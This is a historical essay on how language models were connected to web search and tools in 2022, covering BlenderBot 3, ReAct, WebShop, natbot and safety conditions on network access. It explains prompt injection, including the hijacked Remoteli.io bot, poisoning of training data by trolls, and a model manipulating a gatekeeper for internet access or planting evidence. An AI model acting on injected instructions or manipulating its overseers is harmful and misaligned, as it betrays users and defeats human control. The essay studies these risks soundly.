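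The team also built a version that continues a text instead of chatting, based on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They gave it the opening "In recent developments we have learned the following about", followed by one of 100 topics from the news of January 2022. People with internet access then checked what each model wrote. A single continuation could contain both true and false information.

| Model | Some true information | Some false information | Mentions recent events |
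|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 58% | 62% | 4% |
| SeeKeR, 1.5 billion | 43% | 58% | 15% |
| SeeKeR, with "January 2022" added to each query | 43% | 51% | 19% |

Search greatly improved SeeKeR, a small model, but GPT-3 still produced true information more often. About half of SeeKeR's continuations contained an error, even with the month added to the search query.

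Some of these errors came from the model and some from the web. SeeKeR credited the author Terry Teachout with a book by Michelle Alexander, because one of the pages it retrieved mentioned books by both. In a conversation about the film director Wong Kar-wai, it used a birth date from the film site IMDb that differed from Wikipedia's by two years.

### How BlenderBot 3 wrote a reply

SeeKeR searched before every reply. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) added modules for deciding when to search and for using a long-term memory like BlenderBot 2's. As in SeeKeR, a single model performed every step except the search itself.

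When a user sent a message, the model determined whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory. To search, it wrote a query, which a program sent to the search engine Mojeek. The model then copied relevant text from the results. To consult its memory, it selected a stored note. If it needed neither, it chose a person or thing mentioned earlier in the conversation to keep the reply on topic. It then wrote the reply from the conversation and whatever it had gathered.

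The team trained BlenderBot 3 to decide when to search partly with a rough rule. Questions from quiz datasets always counted as needing a search, while small talk counted only if it mentioned a particular person or thing. The system had no module for following links, filling in forms or posting, so its web access was about as narrow as BlenderBot 2's.

Meta made versions with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion weights. The largest was about 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2. The smallest used the same base model as SeeKeR, and the other two used OPT, a family of language models that Meta had released earlier in 2022. Anyone could download the two smaller versions, but researchers had to request the largest because the team expected larger models to have more potential for misuse.

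These are crowdworkers' ratings of individual replies in short conversations:

| Model | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Consistent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |
| SeeKeR | 41.0% | 3.8% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion weights | 46.3% | 3.3% | 80.6% | 89.0% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion weights | 46.4% | 2.1% | 85.8% | 88.1% |

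The largest version seemed no more knowledgeable than the smallest, which suggests that search and training data mattered more here than size. In its launch announcement, Meta AI (2022) claimed that BlenderBot 3 was factually incorrect 47% less often than BlenderBot 2. The figures in the table show a reduction of about a third, which was not statistically significant.

Small differences in such ratings are somewhat suspect anyway. In the March test, which used the same set-up, crowdworkers rated SeeKeR as more consistent and more engaging than BlenderBot 2, but in August they rated BlenderBot 2 higher on both measures.

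The team also asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, for the latest news about people and things in the headlines in July 2022. When ties were excluded, judges found BlenderBot 3's answer more current in 82% of comparisons, but more truthful in only 51%. InstructGPT often avoided false statements by replying that it hadn't heard anything lately. BlenderBot 3 more often copied details from its search results, some of which were wrong or out of date.

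### What "continually learns" meant

The full title of the BlenderBot 3 paper describes "a deployed conversational agent that continually learns to responsibly engage". According to a footnote on "continually", training happens in large batches and "the model is not updated online". Meta would collect conversations and feedback from the website, train a new version on them later and then release it, so nothing a user typed could change the weights of the version already in use.

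Meta AI's announcement claimed that "as more people interact with the model, the more it learns from its experiences", but the evidence for this came mostly from paid crowdworkers in earlier experiments. When the website opened, Meta had not yet trained any version of BlenderBot 3 on the public's conversations.

### Which kinds of feedback helped

Xu and colleagues had run the crowdworker experiments, asking people to get help from chatbots with everyday tasks. After each reply, the worker marked whether it was satisfactory. If not, the worker explained in writing what was wrong and chose whether the main fault was in the search query, the use of the results or something else. The worker then supplied a better query, picked out the useful part of the results or wrote a better reply. The chatbot used this correction in its next turn, so that one bad search didn't ruin the rest of the conversation.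 The resulting dataset has more than 210,000 messages.

The researchers then trained BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR on different parts of this feedback and had crowdworkers chat with the resulting models. The table shows the share of replies that the workers considered good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
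| Good or bad ratings, used to choose among finished replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad ratings, used while writing (Director) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to particular steps, such as the query | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to particular steps, plus ratings with Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Director uses ratings to guide the model as it writes. One part of the model predicts the next token as usual. A second part, trained on good and bad examples, estimates whether each possible token suits a good reply. The program combines the two probabilities, so it can choose a less common token over the one that would normally come next. Choosing among finished replies instead would help only if at least one of them were good.

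Corrections to particular steps were the most useful single kind of feedback, probably because they identify which step went wrong. With these corrections, workers blamed a poor query for 8.6% of SeeKeR's replies, down from 11.9%. But simple ratings, used with Director, did almost as well for SeeKeR and took far less effort to give.

The 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, whose training included these corrections, gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B prompted with only a few examples. Feedback on small models therefore seems useful for much larger ones, but the whole gap can't be attributed to feedback because BlenderBot 3 was also trained on many other dialogue datasets. Meta AI's announcement presented Director as part of BlenderBot 3's approach, but according to Shuster and colleagues, the released version did not use it yet.

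Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the public might not put up with such detailed questions. On Meta's website, users could give a message a thumbs up or thumbs down, choose a reason for disliking it and write a comment, but they could not supply a better search query or pick out the right passage. In early use of the largest version, they liked 4% of its messages, disliked about 3% and left the rest unrated. The public trial could supply many more conversations than the crowdworker study, but it left out the kind of feedback that had helped most.

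### Defences against offensive output and hostile users

BlenderBot 3 had two sets of defences, one for the conversation in progress and one for later training.

A separate classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. It gave prepared responses on self-harm and on medical topics such as covid. BlenderBot 2's developers had trained safety into the model itself, but Shuster and colleagues found a separate classifier safer. The team also trained the model on examples of people responding gracefully when someone objects to what they said.

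In tests without these filters, automatic tools flagged 1.1% of the largest model's replies to harmless messages, 21.7% of its replies to openly unsafe messages, and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages designed to be hard to detect. The original BlenderBot did better on the last group, at 16.1%.

The second set of defences was meant to stop hostile users from corrupting the training data. Shuster and colleagues mention Tay when they warn that some people giving feedback to a public chatbot may be adversarial. They describe the danger people usually associate with Tay, though they do not present any particular defence as a response to what happened to it.

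Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to find such users, whom they call trolls. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labeled by simulated users. With honest labels, the classifier was wrong 4% of the time. When half the data came from trolls who usually gave the wrong label, the error rate rose to 31%.

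Their most successful methods rely on the fact that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. A model trained on part of the data predicts labels for the rest, and its predictions show how far to trust each label. One method combines trust in a message with trust in its author:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

If a message has a trust value of 0.6, the user's other messages average 0.2, and α is 0.5, the message's score is 0.4. A program that removes everything scoring below 0.5 would discard this message, although its own trust value would have passed. This method cut the error rate to 15%. A stricter method, which dropped the least trustworthy users and then removed suspicious messages from everyone else, cut it to 12%. Knowing exactly which messages to remove would have cut the error rate to 8%.

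The methods failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write only offensive messages, word them to be hard to detect and label them all safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% against these trolls, and the stricter method raised it to 28%. This matters for a public chatbot because its users don't label their own messages. Ju and colleagues note that every message from the BlenderBot 3 website counted as safe by default, just as a gaslight troll's would. They also tested their methods on 527 messages from 81 real conversations and report that judging users as well as messages improved detection there too. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from the early days of the site.

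Some users were hostile. Crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of the public's messages to be bad, and 42% of those, or about one in eight of all the messages sampled, to be rude or inappropriate.

### The public trial

Users had to be over 18 and in the United States. They had to accept that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it into offensive ones. They could untick a box to keep their conversation out of the research data. They could also click on a message to see how the chatbot had produced it, including any search query, the page it used and the text it copied.

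Reporters and other users quickly found faults in the chatbot. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that it made antisemitic remarks and expressed uncertainty about whether Joe Biden was president. Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* described a similar mistake. Futurism's *Chatty Cathy* reported that the chatbot claimed the philanthropist George Soros "has been known to create" viruses such as swine flu. It also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative", according to Information Age.

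A CNN Business story carried by KION compared the episode to Tay. It quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who advised people not to take such systems seriously because they "just don't understand the world that they're talking about".

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on 8 August that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demonstrations were important for making chatbots robust. Meta had warned users at launch that the chatbot could still make rude or offensive comments, as Fortune (2022) noted. Meta kept its chatbot online, whereas Microsoft had taken its own offline in 2016.

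Pineau also reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and that a quarter of participants had given feedback. Of 260,000 chatbot messages, users had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic.

The first figure amounts to about 290 messages, which is low for a chatbot that so many people were trying to provoke. It probably understates the problem, because it includes only messages that people complained about, and three-quarters of participants gave no feedback. Users who coaxed the chatbot into an antisemitic remark to share a screenshot had little reason to report it to Meta, and those who already believed a conspiracy theory might not have seen anything wrong with a message repeating it.

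### Errors from search and errors from the model

In tests, crowdworkers judged that 7.5% of the largest version's replies went wrong because of a poor search query, 11.6% because of how the model used the search results, and 8.2% because of some other fault in the reply. These rough judgements suggest that finding and using the right page caused more problems than writing the reply.

Some of the published failures clearly came from the model. In a conversation about Coney Island, it used a Wikipedia article to bring up the Thunderbolt roller coaster but missed the part about the ride's demolition in 2000. Its reply to another user included the statement that it had taste buds, the sort of claim a model picks up by imitating human conversation.

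The remarks that made the news are harder to explain. In her statement, Pineau did not trace any of them to a web page or to the model. The chatbot could have called Trump the president because of an old page or because of its training text. The smallest version had trained on Reddit discussions that ended in July 2019, when Trump was in office. Users could have checked by clicking on the message to see a record of the search, which was one of the better features of the design.

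Later evidence also suggests that BlenderBot 3 wrote weak queries. In *Social Commonsense-Guided Search Query Generation for Open-Domain Knowledge-Powered Conversations*, Reddy, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested queries at 200 points in conversations where the user had not asked for anything in particular. Four students rated BlenderBot 3's queries at 2.29 for specificity, compared with 3.51 for a system whose query writer had only 770 million weights. The students still found ChatGPT's replies much more informative, though slightly less coherent, when it used results from BlenderBot 3's queries than when it replied without search.

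### Search, public access and delayed learning together

The chatbot's weights did not change during the trial, so it can't have learned its offensive remarks from other visitors to the site, although Futurism's article described them as the result of "bots learning to say weird, bigoted stuff". They came from its earlier training, from web pages or from the conversation it was having at the time. Training in batches therefore prevented the live corruption that people feared after Tay, but it did nothing about offensive material that the model already contained or could find online.

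It also moved the risk to the next version. Shuster and colleagues recognized this and wrote that a model trained on the new data "must therefore not be deployed until a sufficient study" of the effect on its safety. They did not define "sufficient", but the requirement was more explicit than any Microsoft had announced before releasing Tay or Facebook before releasing BlenderBot 2. It covered learning from users, and the paper contains no similar condition for search.

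The safety checks also focused on what people said and read. Shuster and colleagues describe no filter on the chatbot's search queries and no test of whether a hostile web page could steer its replies. A bad reply caused by such a page would have appeared in Meta's figures only if a user flagged it, and it would have been categorized only as inappropriate, nonsensical or off topic. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the risks of live search, even though search was available in tens of thousands of conversations.

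In June 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* introduced BlenderBot 3x, which Meta had fine-tuned, as planned, on conversations and feedback from the public site. People rated it above BlenderBot 3, so the public's data was useful despite the trolls. Meta released the data to other researchers and reported that problems remained in conversations with both versions.

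## How web-connected models spread beyond the large laboratories in 2022

OpenAI's contractors spent thousands of hours producing the training data for WebGPT. By October 2022, researchers could get a large language model to look things up on Wikipedia by putting six worked examples in its prompt. A model prompted this way answered far fewer questions correctly than specially trained systems did, but the method needed no training, and anyone with access to a large model could copy it.

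### The tool-use loop

In tool use, a model writes text that a program executes as a call to other software. The usual arrangement is a short loop:

1. A programmer writes a prompt that shows which actions are available, often through a few examples, and adds the user's question.
2. The model writes its next action as text.
3. The program stops the model, reads the text and carries out the action.
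4. The program adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished or reaches a step limit. The program has to stop the model after each action because the model would otherwise keep writing and make up the result.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google, gave the loop a form that many programmers copied. The model could search for a Wikipedia article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence on the page that contained a given word, or finish with an answer. Before each of these actions, it wrote a "thought", a sentence or two of reasoning. A thought has no effect outside the prompt, but it stays there for the model to use in later steps.

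One of the examples in the prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. Answering takes two steps, because the name of the area has to come first. The researchers wrote out the whole process by hand for the model to imitate:

1. The first thought sets out the plan, which is to find the area and then its elevation. The action is a search for "Colorado orogeny". The program returns the opening of the article, which does not mention an eastern sector.
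2. The next action looks up "eastern sector" on the same page. The program returns a sentence saying that it extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name refers to two different regions.
4. The next thought picks the American region, and a search for "High Plains (United States)" returns a passage giving elevations of 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last action finishes with that range as the answer.

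The third step shows why a loop can do better than a single search. The first query for the area failed, but the model could use the failure message to write a better one. In DeepMind's few-shot system from March, a program sent the user's question to Google once, and the model could not try again.

### Calculators and databases

By May, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) had already described a way to hand work to other software in *MRKL Systems*. In their design, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, a small neural network called the router sends each input to the module that suits it best, which could be a calculator, a currency converter, a company's database or an ordinary language model. They argued that a language model, however large, can't know today's exchange rate or a company's client list, and that it is the wrong tool for arithmetic.

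AI21's experiments focused on arithmetic. GPT-3 got 80.4% of three-digit additions right, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. AI21's model only had to pick out the numbers and the operation and pass them to a calculator. After training only on single-digit sums, it handled additions of up to nine digits without an error. But when the team trained it on numerals and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy fell to 15.6%. Every error came from passing the calculator the wrong input.

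In *TALM*, a Google paper from later in May, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) reduced the number of human examples needed. Their model started with a few demonstrations of a tool, tried the tool on new problems, and then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. It searched stored documents, not the live web. The researchers expected models to benefit from software that changes things as well as software that looks things up.

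Self-Ask, which Ofir Press and colleagues published in October, used a live search engine. They had found that GPT-3 models could often answer each step of a two-step question correctly but failed to combine the answers. A model might correctly name a book's author and, when asked separately, give that author's birth year, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong, and reports that the gap persists in newer models.

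In Self-Ask, the model writes out each follow-up question before answering it. Because these questions have a fixed format, a program can pick them out, send them to Google and insert the answers. Writing out the steps improved accuracy on its own, and adding the search engine improved it further.

### What looking things up added

ReAct's results on factual questions were less impressive than its later popularity might suggest. Yao and colleagues tested it with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from multiple pages, and FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

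| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning without actions | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without reasoning | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority answer from 21 attempts at reasoning | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct first, then the majority answer if ReAct fails | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority answer first, then ReAct if there is no clear majority | 34.2% | 64.6% |
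| Best specially trained system | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, the model did slightly worse with Wikipedia than when it answered from its weights. The search tool was deliberately crude and mostly found a page only if the model gave the exact title. Methods that combined Wikipedia searches with the knowledge in the model's weights did best, so each source was useful where the other failed.

Access to Wikipedia changed the kind of mistakes the model made more than the number. The researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by ReAct, and as many by the method that reasoned without looking anything up. Hallucination caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed mostly because of poor reasoning (47%), which included repeating the same step, and searches that returned nothing useful (23%). Readers can spot repeated steps and failed searches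 in the record more easily than invented facts, which look like any other sentence.

ReAct used live Wikipedia pages, which occasionally lowered its score. One question asked for the size of a hotel that had grown since the test's answer was recorded. ReAct found the current figure, which was marked wrong because it didn't match the older answer.

ReAct had a clearer advantage on tasks that required many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, it completed 71% of the tasks with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance in games like this to examples that closely resembled the task, not to the interleaved reasoning. It also reports that small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, could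 make the method perform worse. Programmers who copied ReAct for a new purpose would therefore have had less reason to expect similar results.

### A simulated shop and two real ones

Some of the same researchers had already built *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated online shop where models can practise actions that would have consequences on a real site. It has 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 shopping instructions collected from crowdworkers. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The model searches, opens product pages, chooses options such as size and colour, and clicks "Buy", which ends the attempt.

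A program scores each purchase without human help:

score = type match × (matching attributes + matching options + price within limit) / (attributes + options + 1)

The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the score's denominator is 4. A waterproof shoe in the right colour and within the price limit but with a hard sole scores 3/4. Only a full score counts as a success.

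The researchers trained models on about a thousand human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning inside the simulation. They also tested the models on the live Amazon and eBay sites with 100 instructions.

| Share of successful purchases | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the whole instruction and pick the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
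| Demonstrations and reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

The figures for people are not quite comparable, because the WebShop column includes only the best workers. The real-site results come from 100 instructions, so they have a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points. Even so, models trained only in a simulation did about as well on Amazon, so a developer could teach this skill without giving a model access to live sites during training. In October, ReAct reached 40.0% in the simulated shop with one example in its prompt.

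The models could search Amazon and eBay and open product pages there, but they bought nothing, because the program did not pass on clicks on an option or on "Buy" to the sites and used them only to calculate the score. The WebShop paper gives safety as a reason for the simulation and contrasts it with WebGPT's direct use of the web. This goes further than *World of Bits*, whose summary justified its recorded websites by reproducibility. The ReAct paper similarly warns that a model connected to the web could look up private information or take harmful actions. It limited the model to Wikipedia and WebShop, where the model could neither edit an article nor make a real purchase.

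### natbot, ACT-1 and LangChain

Programmers outside the universities and large laboratories soon built systems without those limits. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, published a small program called natbot on the code-sharing site. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its date as 29 September 2022 and its size as about 7 kilobytes. The next day, in *nat/natbot*, a note on a programmer's blog, Willison (2022) called it an "extremely devious hack" and explained that it opened a browser and passed GPT-3 a description of the page.

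In natbot, GPT-3 output commands to scroll, click, or type into a numbered field. One version of the typing command also pressed Enter to submit the form, which WebGPT's read-only browser had no command to do. natbot could therefore fill in a restaurant booking form on a real site, one of the examples in its prompt. By default, it displayed each command and waited for the user's approval, so it relied on the user to catch mistakes.

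On *natbot*'s project page, Friedman listed five ideas for improving how the program worked, including writing a better prompt and using several browser tabs.

The start-up Adept had shown a more polished system two weeks earlier. Its founders had set up the company in January, according to VentureBeat's *Adept AI Labs discusses new foundation model at Oracle CloudWorld* (2022). Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), published on 14 September, announced a model that used a browser extension to click, type and scroll. It also stated the larger aim of training a model to use "every software tool, API, and webapp that exists". In one demonstration, the model recorded a sales call in a customer database. Adept showed videos but did not release the model, so outsiders could not measure how often it failed.

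Habryka had named Adept in August as a company that might be following WebGPT's direction. ACT-1 fits his prediction about where the field was heading, but it is weak evidence that WebGPT was the cause. Adept started work only weeks after OpenAI published the WebGPT paper, and it had its own reasons for wanting software that does office work.

LangChain, an open-source library that Harrison Chase released in October 2022, made the methods even easier to use. It soon included ready-made versions of MRKL, ReAct, Self-Ask and natbot, so programmers could connect a model to a search engine in a few lines of code without reading the papers.

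| System | Month in 2022 | What the model could reach | Could it submit a form on a real site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRKL | May | A calculator in the tests; live databases in the design | Only if a developer connected software that did so |
| TALM | May | Stored documents and a mathematics tool | No |
| WebShop | July | A simulated shop, with limited tests on Amazon and eBay | No |
| ACT-1 | September | Websites in a user's browser | Yes |
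| natbot | September | Websites in general | Yes |
| ReAct | October | Live Wikipedia and simulated tasks | No |
| Self-Ask | October | Live Google results | No |

By July 2024, 1,881 people had bookmarked natbot on GitHub and 281 had made their own copies. Those totals date from almost two years after its release, so they are weak evidence of early interest, and a bookmark doesn't mean that anyone ran the program. Other projects are better evidence that programmers were taking up the idea. In *ActGPT*, Yihui He, a computer-vision researcher who described himself as new to language models, connected GPT-3 to a browser. He demonstrated it searching Wikipedia, then writing and publishing a post about ChatGPT on Twitter. He recommended natbot to his readers but noted that his own program worked differently, by having GPT-3 write code to control the browser. Another project, browserpilot, took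 its prompts from Yihui He's code and its way of simplifying web pages from Friedman's, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms.

By then, researchers were treating the subject as a field of its own. In February 2023, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues published *Augmented Language Models*, a survey of work on models that break a task into steps and call outside software. They wrote that such models can learn to "use tools, and even act".

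### Prompt injection

In September 2022, while these tools were appearing, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 ignoring its developer's instructions and following contrary ones in the text it was supposed to process. The blogger Simon Willison named the problem prompt injection. The security company Preamble later said it had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May.

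A public example followed within days on Twitter, where the job site Remoteli.io ran a bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users found they could redirect the bot with their posts, and made it claim responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The bot went offline after hundreds of people joined in. The result resembled Tay's "repeat after me", but Remoteli.io had not built in a repeat command. Its bot followed users' instructions because GPT-3 was good at following instructions in general.

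Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website is run as a command on its database. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a downloaded web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts it should follow.

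This makes the tool-use loop especially exposed, because the program adds every result to the same prompt that holds the instructions. The possible harm depends on what the model can do. If it can only answer, a malicious page can corrupt the answer. If it can also write search queries, the page might cause it to include private information from the conversation in a query. If it can submit forms, the page might cause it to act in the user's name.

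Willison reports in *Codex agent internet access* that OpenAI added internet access to its programming agent Codex in 2025 but left it off by default, warned of prompt injection, and advised users to allow only the sites and request types they needed. In 2026, developers still had no reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in text it was only supposed to read, so they mostly limited what the model could do if it followed them.

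### GPT-4chan

Friedman and He gave models write access for practical tasks, but Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had already done so as a prank in June 2022. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely downloadable model with 6 billion weights, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and misogyny. He then had bots post the model's output on the same board without saying that a machine had written it.

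The bots wrote about 15,000 posts in one day and more than 30,000 in all. The board displays each poster's country, and users grew suspicious of someone who seemed to be writing around the clock from the Seychelles. Many guessed the poster was a bot, but others argued it was a government agent or a team of people.

Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company blocked further downloads, though people already had copies.

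Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford wrote an open letter condemning the deployment, and several hundred researchers signed it. They objected that Kilcher had added many hateful posts to a community already linked to white-supremacist violence, including the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before, and that he had deceived their readers. They also thought his conduct undermined responsible research. They did not object to training a model on toxic text in itself, because such training can help researchers detect toxic text.

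Kilcher called the project light-hearted trolling and asked his critics for a concrete example of someone it had harmed. Such an example is hard to find because the board was already full of similar posts. But harm would be just as hard to trace to a single human poster, and Kilcher had experimented on people who had not agreed to take part. The medical AI researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner said no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Miller and colleagues had asked for that kind of review after Tay.

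Better testing might have prevented Tay's offensive posts, but it would not have stopped GPT-4chan, because offensive posts were what its developer wanted.

### What one laboratory could still restrict

OpenAI had limited WebGPT through the browser program rather than the model. Friedman connected a model from the same GPT-3 family to his own program and chose its commands, so OpenAI's decision to leave out commands for filling in forms did not affect him. A laboratory's rules for how its own researchers connect a model to the web do not apply to customers who rent the model.

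OpenAI still had some control over those customers because GPT-3 ran on its computers. It could have closed accounts or forbidden certain uses, and a stream of prompts describing web pages would not have been hard to recognize. Nobody had this control over GPT-J or the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3 once people had downloaded them.

A laboratory could slow the spread of tool use in 2022 by keeping its best model to itself, because the loop worked badly with small models. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, ReAct did worse on HotpotQA than any of the simpler methods. But after fine-tuning on just 3,000 successful attempts, the 8-billion-weight model using ReAct beat every prompting method they tried with the 62-billion-weight one. A small group could afford training on that scale, so withholding the best model probably could not have prevented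 the spread.

Nakano and colleagues had feared that a model trained by reinforcement learning on the live web might learn to plant its own evidence. natbot, ActGPT and the Remoteli.io bot could not learn to do this because their models' weights stayed fixed. Only people who could train a capable model could create the risk, and there were few of them in 2022. A laboratory could have removed the risk from its own models by keeping their reinforcement learning off the live web, whatever outside programmers did. To prevent something like natbot, it would have had to set rules for the customers who rented its models and keep the weights private.

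## Whether network access was a safety threshold before ChatGPT

None of the laboratories that connected language models to the web before November 2022 published a test that a model had to pass to get access. OpenAI came closest, with the principle in the WebGPT paper and with outside tests of GPT-4. It began recruiting experts for those tests three months before it released ChatGPT. Most teams did limit what their models could do online, but often for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

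### Four strengths of condition

Developers can make network access depend on safety more or less firmly. From strongest to weakest, they can impose:

- a ban, which keeps the model off the network on safety grounds, whatever anyone has learned about it
- a test, in which the model must get a stated result before it goes online
- a principle, which makes access depend on evidence of safety without naming a test
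- a mention, which lists the connection, or what comes through it, among the system's risks

Limits on a model that is already connected are a separate matter, so they have their own column in this table.

| System | Access | When live | Risks its makers named | Limits | Reason given for the limits | Condition on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Posting on Twitter, replying on messaging platforms | Run time | Abuse by users | Content filters | Preventing abuse | None at launch, a principle afterwards |
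| DrQA to RETRO | Stored text | Never | Misuse of generated text (RAG) | Fixed copies | Comparable results, speed, training | None |
| World of Bits | Recorded websites | Offline | None in the paper's summary | Saved responses | Reproducibility | None |
| BlenderBot 2 | Live search | Run time | Toxic, biased and false pages | Checks on replies | Offensive language | Mention |
| WebGPT | Live search, following links | Training and run time | Planted evidence, other side effects, overreliance | No forms or typed addresses | Cited as keeping the risk of side effects low | Principle |
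| LaMDA | Search snippets, calculator, translator | Run time | Harmful, unjust or false replies | Reply filter, cap on queries | Safe replies, no endless loops | None |
| Gopher with few-shot search | Live search using the user's exact question | Run time | Misinformation, harmful pages | No queries of its own | An adequate first step | Mention |
| GopherCite | Live search using the user's exact question | Run time at least | Unreliable pages, one-sided quotations | No queries of its own | None given | Mention |
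| Sparrow | Live search using its own queries | Training and run time | Pages that support prohibited advice | Search and conversation only | "Safety reasons", unexplained, in its prompt | Mention |
| WebShop | Simulated shop, searches on Amazon and eBay | Run time | Unsafe actions on real sites | No real purchases | Safety, among others | Ban during training |
| BlenderBot 3 | Live search | Run time | Offensive or false replies, hostile users | Filters, delayed retraining | Offensive output, corrupted training data | None for search, a principle for retraining |
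| natbot | Whole web, including forms | Run time | None stated | User approves each command by default | None given | None |
| ReAct | Live Wikipedia, simulated tasks | Run time | Private information, harmful actions | No editing or buying | Safety | Mention |

Only WebGPT's developers stated a principle about web access. Microsoft's condition for bringing back Tay and Meta's condition for releasing a retrained BlenderBot 3 both concerned what the public might do to a chatbot.

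The conditions also had little to do with how much access a system had. Tay and natbot were the only systems in the table that could change something on a real site, and both went online without a published condition. WebShop's researchers were far more cautious about training, but they described no safety test before letting the trained models search Amazon and eBay.

These ratings cover only what developers published, and laboratories rarely publish their internal reviews. A manager at Google or DeepMind may have refused to connect a model until somebody checked it. According to Paul Christiano, people at OpenAI had at least informal conversations about WebGPT's risks. But at least one team, at Meta, published its condition for releasing a retrained chatbot, so the absence of any similar test for web access across so many papers is some evidence that such tests were rare. An internal document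 would be much better evidence of a threshold if it predated the connection, set a required result and named someone who could refuse.

### General safety documents, 2021 and 2022

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, published four months before Facebook released BlenderBot 2, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) studied systems that act only by producing text. They worried that such a system could manipulate a human gatekeeper into letting it "freely interact with the internet", and cited Yudkowsky's 2002 text on containment. The example assumes that the system starts offline and that a person controls its access. Their discussion of manipulation does not say what evidence the gatekeeper should ask for.

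Kenton and colleagues thought text-only systems were arguably safer than systems that take physical actions, because text gives a system less control over its surroundings. They acknowledged that the distinction is fuzzy, since someone could connect a model's text to physical machinery. Developers soon connected models' text to software, as in WebGPT.

A larger DeepMind group (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The risks include discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and environmental damage, but not network access. The malicious uses they describe include scams, disinformation and code for cyberattacks, but in those cases a person deliberately uses the model to do harm.

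Weidinger and colleagues' report excludes most of what worried Nakano and colleagues. It omits risks from training, risks that depend on a particular application, and risks that require abilities several years away. For some of the last group, it refers readers to Kenton and colleagues and to the 2012 paper on Oracle AI by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. A model that learned to plant evidence on Wikipedia during training could fall outside the report for all three reasons. The report also suggests "constraining access" as a way to reduce harm, but this appears to mean people's access to the model, not the model's access to anything else.

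OpenAI faced the problem more directly once it began selling outside programmers access to its models through an API in June 2020. In 2022, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, set out rules for such services in *Best practices for deploying language models*. It recommended that companies forbid spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and enforce their rules with measures such as rate limits, monitoring and "application approval prior to production access".

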